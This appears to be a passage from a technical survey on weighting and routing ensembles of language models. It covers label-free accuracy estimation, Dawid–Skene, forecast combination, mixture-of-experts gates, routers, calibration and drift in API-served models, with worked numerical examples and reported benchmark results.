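Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong answers. With one of each, a perfect score on 10 questions gives a weight of 2.40. In simulations with five members whose accuracies were drawn at random between 0 and 1, this smoothed rule beat the alternatives at every test size. The unsmoothed log-odds overtook the much cruder weight $k/m - 1/2$ only at about 60 labelled questions per member.

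The imaginary results can also express a prior belief about the panel. If similar models usually score about 70%, one can set $\alpha = 14$ and $\beta = 6$. Every member then starts with a weight of 0.85, and a member that gets its first 10 answers right rises to only 1.39. The weights can differ more as evidence accumulates.

Weights can work well even when the answer key used to set them is poor. Abramowitz and Mattei consider a judge that is right only 60% of the time and rates each expert by how often the two agree. In their five-member example, the resulting weights are much too small but keep nearly the right proportions, and the vote scores 0.898 instead of 0.900. This works because the judge's errors are independent of the experts'. A language model that grades near-copies of itself would overrate them because it shares their errors.

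### Estimating accuracy without labels

Often nobody has an answer key, for instance when the panel's job is to label data. The members' accuracies still leave a trace in how often they agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent members agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Doubling the rate at which models $i$ and $j$ agree and subtracting one gives $(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$. Suppose model A agrees with B on 66% of questions and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. The three products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives $(2p_A-1)^2 = 0.64$, so A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 70% for B and C.

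However, the square root can be positive or negative, so accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement as 90%, 70% and 70%. Choosing between them requires assuming that most members are better than chance.

### The Dawid–Skene method

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The method uses its current estimates of the members' accuracies to work out the probable right answers, then re-estimates the accuracies by comparing the members' outputs with those answers, and repeats both steps.

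In this small table, five models answer seven questions, and nobody knows the right answers.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, 4–1 |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no, 4–1 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, 4–1 |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no, 3–2 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes, 3–2 |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no, 3–2 |
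| 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no, 3–2 |

The simplest version gives each model a single accuracy. It begins by using the vote shares as probabilities, so "yes" has a probability of 80% on question 1 and 40% on question 7. A model's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the answers it gave. For A this is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 7, or 66%, and B gets the same. C, D and E each get 54%.

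The method then recomputes the answers with these accuracies. On question 7, the odds of "yes" are the square of A's and B's odds of being right, divided by the cube of the other three models' odds, which comes to 2.2 to 1. This raises the probability of "yes" from 40% to 69%, so A and B, which usually side with the majority, outweigh the other three. Scoring the models against the new probabilities raises the estimated accuracy of A and B to 77% and lowers that of the others to 48%. After a few more rounds, A and B approach 100%, the others approach 43%, and "yes" on question 7 becomes almost certain.

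That certainty rests on seven questions and on the assumption that A and B make errors independently. They gave the same answer every time. If they are two versions of one model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and the method is wrong to treat them as independent.

The full method replaces the single accuracy with a table for each member, the *confusion matrix*, whose entry $\theta_i(j \mid k)$ is the probability that member $i$ answers $j$ when the right answer is $k$. It can therefore correct for a model that says "yes" too often. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which recommends the method when models have different error patterns, gives the two steps. In the first, the probability that $k$ is the right answer to question $x$ is

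$$q_x(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_{i} \theta_i(a_i \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the overall share of questions with the answer $k$ and $a_i$ is member $i$'s answer. The second step updates the table by counting, with each question weighted by its probability:

$$\theta_i(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,a_i = j} q_x(k)}{\sum_x q_x(k)}$$

The more detailed version needs more data because it has more free parameters. With nine members and four options, it has 111, compared with nine for the simple version (*TrueLabel + Confusions*, 2012).

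### Label-free weights on large test sets

Ai and colleagues propose two ways to estimate models' accuracies without labels, and both then use the log-odds vote. OW-L extends the agreement calculation to larger panels by searching for the accuracies that best reproduce how often each pair of models gave each combination of answers. OW-I first answers every question provisionally with another rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), and then scores each model against those answers.

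ISP adjusts the vote count for how predictable each vote was. For each member, it estimates how likely that member would have been to give an answer if the others had answered differently, and subtracts these probabilities from the answer's votes. Suppose two of four models are always right and the other two guess at random. When the always-right pair says "yes" and the other two say "no", the plain vote is tied. From the records, ISP estimates that each always-right model would have said "no" if its partner had, so it subtracts little from the votes for "yes" and picks "yes" every time.

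Ai and colleagues tested eight models from four families, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, in 16 panels with one member from each family. The tasks were to pick the better of two responses (UltraFeedback), answer questions with four options (MMLU), and predict whether a woman in an Indian maternal health programme will listen to the next call (ARMMAN). The panel made up of the stronger model from each family scored as follows.

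| Test | Plain vote | Dawid–Skene | OW-L | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.08% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.10% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.49% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

OW-I scored the same as OW-L in all three rows. The gain over the plain vote is real, since MMLU alone supplied 109,820 questions, but it is about one point, and on MMLU the best single model still scored 0.65 points higher than the weighted panel. Ai and colleagues leave that model out of the comparison because, they say, finding it requires labels. But their own method ranks the members without labels, so the top-ranked model would be the natural baseline.

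Some of the larger gains probably came from relying on a single model. OW-L's biggest improvement was on ARMMAN, from 70.10% to 84.30%, with a panel of GPT-3.5, Phi-4 and two small models. It scored exactly 84.30% with all four panels that contained GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, whichever Qwen and Llama models joined them. This suggests that one member, probably Phi-4, had enough weight to decide every question.

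### Keeping the distributions, then weighting the members

Weighting the members can improve a vote, and so can using their full answer distributions instead of only their top answers. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) measured these two improvements separately. They combined nine small models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, on 1,560 questions from four tests. They sampled eight answers per question from each model and used the share of samples for each answer as that model's distribution.

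Their method, the jury, estimates one accuracy per model with the simple version of Dawid–Skene. It then scores each answer by multiplying each model's share for that answer by the model's log-odds weight and adding up the results. For comparison, they also estimated the accuracies from labelled questions.

| What the rule uses | Equal weights | Weights from labels | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
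| One answer per model | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Shares of all eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Keeping the distributions raised the plain vote by 8.4 points, and weighting the members added another 5.5. The extra samples alone gained almost nothing under equal weights (middle row). In the other order, weighting the single answers gained 9.3 points and keeping the distributions added 4.6, so the two improvements are about equally important on this panel.

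Weights mattered this much because the models' accuracies varied so widely, from 24.4% to 75.0%. The plain vote scored 12 points lower than the best model. The full method beat that model by only 2 points, and nearly all of the margin came from the school maths problems, where it was 20 points ahead. It roughly tied with the best model on the two largest tests.

Weights based on agreement did as well as weights based on 780 labelled questions. The difference was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of −0.6 to +2.0 that allows for refitting the weights on new samples. Rozza and colleagues also ran Ai and colleagues' methods on the multiple-choice questions, using single answers. OW-L scored 71.3% and OW-I 71.6%, compared with 62.3% for the plain vote and 72.4% for the jury.

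Both OW methods ranked the nine models almost exactly as the labels did, but overestimated their accuracy by 14 and 10 points on average. This is probably because the models often made the same mistakes. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answer over 10 points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and without labels, shared errors look the same as agreement on the correct answer. The jury's confidence was inflated in the same way, averaging 99.1% when its accuracy was 76.9%, so its probabilities are not useful, though its answers are. Weighting models by accuracy does not remove the errors they share, as the results from Kohli's judges showed.

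The method can also fail on small panels. When Rozza and colleagues counted each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence instead of eight, average accuracy fell to 15.8% on 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels. In these cases the method treated the models as mostly wrong, so it counted every vote against the answer it was cast for. This failure is easy to detect without labels by comparing the results with a plain vote. In a check on one split of the data, the failed fits matched the plain vote on 17% of questions, and the other fits matched it on 67%.

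### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists ran into the limits of fitted weights long before anyone combined language models. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), a 1989 review raised the question of why the simple average of forecasts was so robust. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson gave the name *forecast combination puzzle* to the finding that simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones that adapt to the data, although in theory the best weights can never be worse than equal ones.

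The main explanation for why a plain average can beat weights estimated from data is that the best weights are unknown and the estimates contain errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises the analysis by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, which found that this can happen if the best weights are close to equal.

Suppose two forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are 0.545 and 0.455, which give the combined forecast a variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.550, so the best weights reduce the variance by less than 1%. With bell-curve errors, weights estimated from 30 past forecasts would typically be off by 0.09, and the variance would average about 0.563. It takes about 120 past forecasts for the estimated weights to do as well as equal ones. If the variances were 1 and 4 instead, equal weights would give 1.25 and the best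 weights 0.80, and ten past forecasts would be more than enough for the estimated weights to beat equal ones.

Another possible explanation is that the weights are out of date, because the process that generates the data has changed since they were fitted. The difference may also be hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same forecasting models, the uncertainty in those models can easily hide even large differences due to the weights.

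The same trade-off appears when language models grade texts. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models, combined each panel's ratings, and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings.

| Texts | Items | Plain mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
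| Dialogue responses | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean with 50 items and better with the full sets. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 probabilities for each judge. Ahn's method, AGORA, uses the order of the ratings and needs only five parameters per judge, one for the judge's reliability and four for how strictly it uses the scale. AGORA beat the mean even with 50 items.

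Ahn also derives how many items a method like AGORA needs before it outperforms the mean. That number is inversely proportional to the square of the spread in the judges' reliability, so doubling the spread cuts it to a quarter. Fitted weights are therefore worthwhile for a panel like the jury's, whose members range from 24% to 75%. For three leading models within a few points of each other, equal weights are a sensible default unless there are hundreds of labelled questions.

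### What fixed weights cannot correct

All of these methods give each member a single set of parameters that applies to every question. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes this assumption in Dawid–Skene as "constant behavior" by the annotators. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their justification roughly assumes each model is equally accurate on all questions, which they call a reasonable approximation when only overall accuracies are available.

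Ai and colleagues prove that differences in difficulty alone do no harm if each question's difficulty scales every member's log-odds by the same factor, because the ratios between the weights then stay the same.

In the jury's panel, however, the models' relative accuracy depended on the subject. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 76.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 57.5% of the maths problems, while OLMo-2-1B was right on 38.3% and 74.2%. A single weight for OLMo is therefore too high for multiple-choice questions and too low for maths. When Rozza and colleagues estimated separate weights for each test, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.3%. The gain was small partly because only 120 of the 1,560 questions were maths problems. A panel like the three specialists would lose much more with fixed weights.

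## Making the weights depend on the question

No set of fixed weights gets the three specialists in physics, law and medicine above 74.8%, while following the right specialist on each question gives 90%. To get closer to 90%, the weights have to change with the question:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is member $i$'s output on question $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the gate gives it. Most gates first compute a score $s_i(x)$ for each member and then turn the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

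$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

This formula is called the *softmax*.

### Training experts to compete

Jacobs and colleagues kept this formula from earlier systems and changed how the gate and the experts learn. The earlier systems minimised the error of the blended output. If $d$ is the right answer, that error is

$$E = \Big(d - \sum_i g_i f_i\Big)^2$$

Suppose the right answer is 10, expert A outputs 9, expert B outputs 13, and the gate gives each a weight of one half. The blend is 11, which is too high, so training lowers both outputs equally until A outputs 8 and B outputs 12. The blend is now right, but A is further from the right answer. Training this way makes the experts' errors cancel, so the system needs both experts on every question.

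Jacobs and colleagues instead imagined that the gate picks a single expert at random, with the weights as probabilities. The error to minimise is then the average error of the expert picked:

$$E = \sum_i g_i\,(d - f_i)^2$$

Now each expert has to get the whole answer right by itself, so A moves up towards 10 and B moves down. But B is three times as far off and moves three times as fast, which is the wrong way round if A is to take over this kind of question. The version that they used in their experiments fixes this:

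$$E = -\log \sum_i g_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d - f_i)^2}$$

It treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve, and $E$ is small when the weighted mixture of these curves makes the right answer likely. Expert $i$ then moves towards the right answer at a speed of $h_i\,|d - f_i|$, where

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d-f_i)^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d-f_j)^2}}$$

is expert $i$'s share of the credit for this case. A's share is 98.2% and B's is 1.8%. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes the two experts.

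| What training minimises | Expert A (outputs 9) | Expert B (outputs 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | Down, 1 | Down, 1 |
| Average error of a randomly picked expert | Up, 1 | Down, 3 |
| The mixture objective | Up, 0.98 | Down, 0.05 |

Under the last objective, A learns 18 times as fast as B from this case, even though B's error is larger. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the best expert learns faster than the others when every expert is off by more than one unit, which is typical early in training.

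The gate learns at the same time. Training changes expert $i$'s score in proportion to $h_i - g_i$, so A's score goes up and B's goes down. On similar questions, A then starts with a larger weight and gets an even larger share of the credit, and this feedback makes the experts specialise.

Suppose the right answer is 10 on half of the questions and 14 on the other half, and each expert can only output one number for all questions. With the mixture objective, A settles near 10 and B, which started closer to 14, settles near 14. The gate learns to tell the two kinds of question apart, and the error almost disappears. If the weights instead stay at one half, the average is the same number for every question, and the best such number is 12, which is always wrong by 2. More capable experts could learn to tell the two kinds apart without a gate, but then each would have to learn to answer both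 kinds.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on distinguishing four vowels spoken by 75 people. They used four or eight experts, each of which could only draw a straight line between two groups of sounds. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and different experts learned to separate different pairs. On speakers who were not in the training data, the mixtures got 90% right, the same as ordinary neural networks of about the same size, but they needed only about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, the gate ended up using only two or three of the experts.

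### Sparse gates in large language models

Ignoring most of the experts did no harm in such a small system, but in a large language model every idle expert wastes memory and training time. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the standard design. For each token, the gate multiplies the token's activations by a learned table of numbers to get one score per expert, then uses the softmax to turn the scores into weights. Only the $k$ experts with the highest weights run. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and with $k = 2$ only the first two run. Mixtral 8x7B picks two of eight experts in each layer, and DBRX picks four of 16. Such models can use as little as 2% to 15% of their parameters on a token.

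Since every mixture-of-experts layer has its own gate, a single physics question passes through many combinations of experts.

Without a correction, the feedback that makes experts specialise also makes the gate favour a few of them, which then improve and get even more tokens. Developers usually prevent this with a *load-balancing* penalty. One common version is

$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\, v_i$$

where $u_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $v_i$ is the average weight that the gate gives it. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if they share the work evenly and 4 if one of them does everything. DeepSeek's engineers found a way to do without the penalty. Their gate adds a bonus to the scores of neglected experts when it chooses which experts to run, but leaves the bonus out when it weights their outputs. They also run a few shared experts on every token, because even loads had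 led the ordinary experts to learn the same basic skills, such as English grammar, over and over.

Load balancing can work against specialisation by subject. Lasy and colleagues argue that a small training batch covers only a few subjects, so a penalty that spreads the batch evenly across the experts sends tokens on the same subject to different ones.

### What those experts specialise in

Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert specializes in one subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of narrow features that a person can usually name. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the gate would choose it and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have one group. The average was 11.3 groups in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the open model OLMoE, compared with about 16.6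 for features drawn at random. Experts are therefore a little more coherent than chance, but each one handles a mix of mostly unrelated things.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in the later layers often do narrow jobs, such as closing the brackets in a mathematical formula, whatever the text is about. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) notes that early studies of multilingual models found experts that mostly served one language, while later work on general models found that the gate's choices only weakly match the subject categories people use.

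Specialisation by subject does show up in the individual neurons inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each neuron in the experts of six models contributed on chat, maths, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The neurons for one kind of text are spread over several experts that also serve other kinds. Even so, experts with more than their share of the neurons for one kind received a larger share of that kind of text than of the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model.

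The gate inside a language model responds to the subject, but its weights reflect whatever division of work among the experts made the next token easiest to predict during training, not how reliable each expert is on physics.

### Routers that pick one model

Outsiders cannot train commercial models together with a gate, so a gate for whole models has to learn from their results. The usual form is a router, which estimates each model's chance $p_i(x)$ of answering question $x$ correctly and sends the question to the model with the highest estimate. A router can also take prices into account. *The Routing Plateau* uses the score

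$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda\, c_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the estimate, $c_i$ is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ says how much cost matters. If a strong model has an 85% chance and a cost of 1, and a cheap one has an 80% chance and a cost of 0.1, the cheap model wins with $\lambda = 0.1$, by 0.71 to 0.67.

One of the simplest routers is also one of the best. It turns the question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the labelled questions with the closest embeddings and picks the model that did best on them. *The Routing Plateau* compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, and this method came first or second on every benchmark. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the per-question oracle.

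The routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall. On 14% of the questions in the nine-model benchmark, at most three models were right. The routers trailed the oracle by 66 points on these questions and by 7 points on the rest, so these questions accounted for 65% of the gap. The routers kept choosing the generally strong models, although the correct answers were spread more evenly over the panel.

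Increasing the training data from about 23,000 labelled questions to about 302,000, while also using a larger embedding model and more thorough training, improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average.

Li and colleagues found much the same with their twenty small models. The five routers they tested had average accuracies from 61.3% to 71.9%. The best single model averaged 68.0%, and knowing the dataset adds 5 points to that. The best router, Avengers, got about three quarters of this gain. It trains no neural network, but sorts the questions into clusters and uses the models that did best in each cluster. On the 12% of questions where at most three models were right, it was right 24.6% of the time. That is better than a random pick, which would be right at most 15% of the time, but it still misses most of the questions where a good choice matters. Among the larger models, the commercial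 router OpenRouter did not beat the best single model.

Chen, who measured the all-wrong rate on 67 models, tested four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and a mix of easier tests. The best single model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%, so a router could gain at most 4.4 points.

| Router | Share of the available gain captured |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the question's words and domain | 9% |
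| Stronger classifier that predicts whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Classifier that predicts the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a short description of each model's strengths | 0% |

The 9% amounts to half a point, and its confidence interval runs from −67% to 50%. GPT-5-mini sent every question to the best single model. The third router lost more than a perfect router could have gained.

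Chen concludes that the question itself is little help in predicting which of the leading models will be right when they disagree. The experiment alone can't establish this, because it had only 480 questions in total, which may have been too few for the routers to learn from. But *The Routing Plateau* reports the same limit with hundreds of thousands of questions, so Chen's explanation is more likely than a shortage of data.

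Routers can still save money by sending easy questions to cheap models. A gate that skips some members of a panel can also save money, though the answers may get worse. *MMoA* (Chu, 2026) added a trained gate to a mixture of agents so that it would call fewer models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares answers to everyday instructions, the share of comparisons it won fell from 59.8% to 58.0%, or from 65.1% to 61.5% after correcting for answer length.

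### Weights from similar past questions

The lookup that a router uses to pick one model can also set weights for several. *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021) does this for models that predict numbers and belong to different owners, who don't want to share their data. When a new case arrives, each owner finds the most similar cases in its own data and measures every model's average squared error on them. It then weights each model in inverse proportion to that error, so errors of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The owners repeatedly average one another's predictions with these weights until they all reach the same number.

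With enough data, the final weights approach the inverse of each model's squared error near the new case. These weights give the most accurate weighted average when the models' errors are independent and zero on average. On the datasets that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the method beat both plain averaging and weighting schemes that had extra labelled data.

For language models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, compute a score for each member from its record on similar questions:

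$$S_i(x) = \frac{\rho_0 + m\,\bar{z}_i}{2\rho_0 + m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of similar past questions found, $\bar{z}_i$ is the member's success rate on them, with more weight on the most similar ones, and $\rho_0$ is the number of imaginary successes, and also of imaginary failures, added to the member's record. Berend and Kontorovich used the same smoothing for fixed weights. With $\rho_0 = 1$, a member with no history scores 0.5, and one that succeeded on 8 of 10 equally similar questions scores 0.75.

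Liu and colleagues use the score only to decide which models to ask first. Of nine models, the five with the highest scores answer at once, and the others follow one at a time if necessary. The system stops when the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than remain. Five matching answers end the vote, because the other four models cannot overturn them. After a 4–1 split, the system asks a sixth model and stops if the count becomes 5–1.

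The method therefore returns the result of a plain vote, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks matched the full vote's, 87.01%. It made an average of 5.84 calls per question instead of 9 and used 44% fewer tokens. Most of the savings came from stopping early. With early stopping, asking the members in random order reduced the calls to 6.32, and asking them in a fixed order reduced them to 5.71, slightly fewer than the order that changes with the question. But the changing order used 17% fewer tokens than the fixed one. A vote of all nine members, weighted by their past accuracy, scored 87.33%, slightly higher than any of these.

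Turning these scores into voting weights would be risky, because "success" here means agreeing with the panel's final answer, and the system has no access to the correct answer. On physics questions, for example, the physics model is right 90% of the time and the other two specialists are each right 55% of the time, but the physics model agrees with the majority 79% of the time and each of the others 75%. The 35-point gap in accuracy shrinks to a 4-point gap in agreement because the two weaker models outvote the physics model whenever they make the same mistake.

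### Weights from stated confidence

An easier way to get weights is to ask each model how confident it is. This needs no record of past questions, but the stated confidence has to reflect how often the model is right. A model is *calibrated* if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a model gives half of its answers with 95% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.125$.

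Miscalibration does the most damage when the combination rule relies heavily on stated confidence. Suppose two models are right 80% of the time and have a stated confidence of 80%, while a third is right 60% of the time but always has a stated confidence of 99%. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, a plain vote is right 83.2% of the time. Log-odds weights, which are the best possible when the probabilities are calibrated, give the third model 4.60 and the other two 1.39 each. The third model then outweighs the other two combined and decides every answer, so accuracy falls to 60%. Using the stated confidences directly as weights gives the same result as a plain vote here, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.99.

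Language models tend to overstate their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain well-calibrated information about whether they are right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Reading the activations would help, but only someone who runs the model can do that.

A simple repair from outside is *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw confidence score by a number $T$ before turning it into a probability. A raw score of 4 corresponds to a confidence of 98%, and with $T = 2$ this becomes 88%. The designer picks the $T$ for each model that gives the lowest calibration error on labelled questions. *Tool-Augmented Hybrid Ensemble Reasoning with Distillation for Bilingual Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) combines the result with each model's success rate on similar problems:

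$$w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\gamma\, c_i(x)\, r_i(x)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\gamma\, c_j(x)\, r_j(x)\big)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the corrected confidence, $r_i$ is the success rate, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring model. If two models both have a corrected confidence of 90%, but one has solved 90% of similar problems and the other 50%, then with $\gamma = 5$ the weights are 0.86 and 0.14.

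Temperature scaling doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence, and calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same score, so in a panel it would have a fixed weight. Weighting by confidence can beat fixed weights only if models are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

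Some models manage this to a degree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks, with 16 samples per question. Weighting each sample by its stated confidence beat a plain vote, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. But the plain vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so part of the gain may come from the change of prompt. Althoubi's much larger comparison found no reliable gain.

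### Switching models at every token

A system with access to the models' next-token probabilities can switch models in the middle of an answer. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) chooses which of several models writes each token. It needs no trained gate, but it requires a *reward model*, a program that scores finished answers.

At each step, every model proposes ten likely next tokens. The system gives each candidate token $z$ from model $j$ the score

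$$J_j(s, z) = Q_j(s, z) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the question plus the answer so far. $Q_j(s,z)$ is the reward that the finished answer could expect if model $j$ added $z$ and wrote the rest. The second term is a penalty that grows as model $j$'s probabilities for the next token move away from those of a reference model, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The token with the highest score goes into the answer, and all the models continue from there. With two models, the system has to estimate 20 expected rewards for each token, which makes this much more expensive than a vote.

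In one example, a user asks for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30. Two models each answer −10 on their own, while Collab, which combines them, answers 0. Across seven test set-ups, Chakraborty and colleagues report an average reward up to 1.56 times that of earlier methods. Collab picks tokens to raise that reward, so GPT-4's ratings of the answers are a more independent check. In those ratings, Collab won or tied 55% to 72% of comparisons with either model alone. It won or tied 50% to 74% against a simpler method that lets the models write whole answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because these figures include ties, the lower ones are compatible with Collab having no advantage.

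Switching helped only when the models were different. With two similar models, the average reward was poor, but it rose as Chakraborty and colleagues added models with different strengths.

### When the specialists are prompts

Tenali and colleagues' panel is an example of one whose members differ too little, as its three experts are prompts to one model. They tested it on ten subjects from MMLU. The gate is a small neural network that takes an embedding of the question as input and sets the parameters of a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products that represents how the experts' answers relate to the right one. The circuit can calculate the probabilities exactly with any expert left out. An expert's credibility on a question is how much the circuit's answer changes when that expert is left out. The final average uses the credibilities as weights, rescaled to add up to one.

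An expert's weight measures its influence on the answer. The weight matches the expert's reliability only if the circuit has learned from the labelled questions which experts are usually right.

| Method | Accuracy | Spread over three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expert alone | 55.40% | ±7.20 |
| Physics expert alone | 60.29% | ±7.38 |
| Computer-science expert alone | 62.13% | ±5.62 |
| Weighted mean, fixed weights | 66.54% | ±4.09 |
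| Weighted mean, weights from the question | 66.54% | ±3.51 |
| The circuit's own answer | 64.83% | ±2.66 |
| Matching expert for each question | 67.16% | ±2.04 |

Tenali and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than static ensembles, but the two weighted means are identical on accuracy. There was little to gain because the prompts changed the model's role but not its knowledge.

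The circuit's own answer had the lowest calibration error of all the methods that Tenali and colleagues compared, though it was less accurate than the fixed weighted mean. Better calibration can be useful if a person checks the low-confidence answers.

### What a gate needs

A gate can help only if the members differ substantially in what they are good at. Suppose a gate for the three specialists identifies the subject correctly with probability $a$ and otherwise sends the question to one of the two wrong models. Its accuracy is $0.55 + 0.35a$, which beats the plain vote's 74.8% when $a$ is above 57%. A gate that identifies the subject correctly 95% of the time reaches 88%. A rough gate is therefore good enough when the specialists are strong. With weak specialists (80% in their own subject and 70% elsewhere), even a perfect gate gains nothing, because the plain vote beats the matching specialist.

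The differences between models also have to be predictable from the question. Among strong models within one subject they seldom seem to be, which would explain why routers do no better than a table of the best model per subject. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving the router the beginning of each model's attempt, which would provide information that isn't in the question.

The gate in *SALUS*, the system for checking database queries, had more information to use. It receives the structure of the query that the agents are judging, such as how many tables it joins, and some agents handle complicated joins better than others. On 298 queries, *SALUS* had an F1 score of 0.919, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of its four agents. F1 combines the share of faulty queries a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program inferred the gate's training labels from other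 evidence, such as whether the query matched the wording of the request, so some of the gain may come from that evidence rather than from the changing weights.

Finally, a gate needs labelled questions, and it needs more of them if it divides the subjects more finely. Suppose two models are right on 75% and 70% of the questions in some subject, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the questions. With 100 labelled questions in that subject, the weaker model scores higher about one time in ten. With 25, it does so about one time in four. A thousand labelled questions are therefore plenty for a gate that distinguishes ten subjects, but may be too few for one that distinguishes forty. If the panel's answers can be checked during use, those questions can be added to the labelled set.

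## Updating the weights as results come in

Fixed weights and gates depend on how the members performed in the past, so they go out of date when a member changes. If correct answers arrive after the panel has answered, a program can use them to keep adjusting the weights.

### Why reliability changes

Providers change models without renaming them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", requested a single token and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in these probabilities means something behind the endpoint has changed. They detected 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes. If each model changed once a year,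 one of the models in a panel of nine would change about every six weeks.

According to Chauvin and colleagues, an endpoint may change because its provider installs new software or hardware, trains the model to resist new jailbreaks, or switches to a lighter model at busy times. The model's label can stay the same throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of an endpoint still called gpt-4o-2024-08-06 although its configuration may differ from the one tested.

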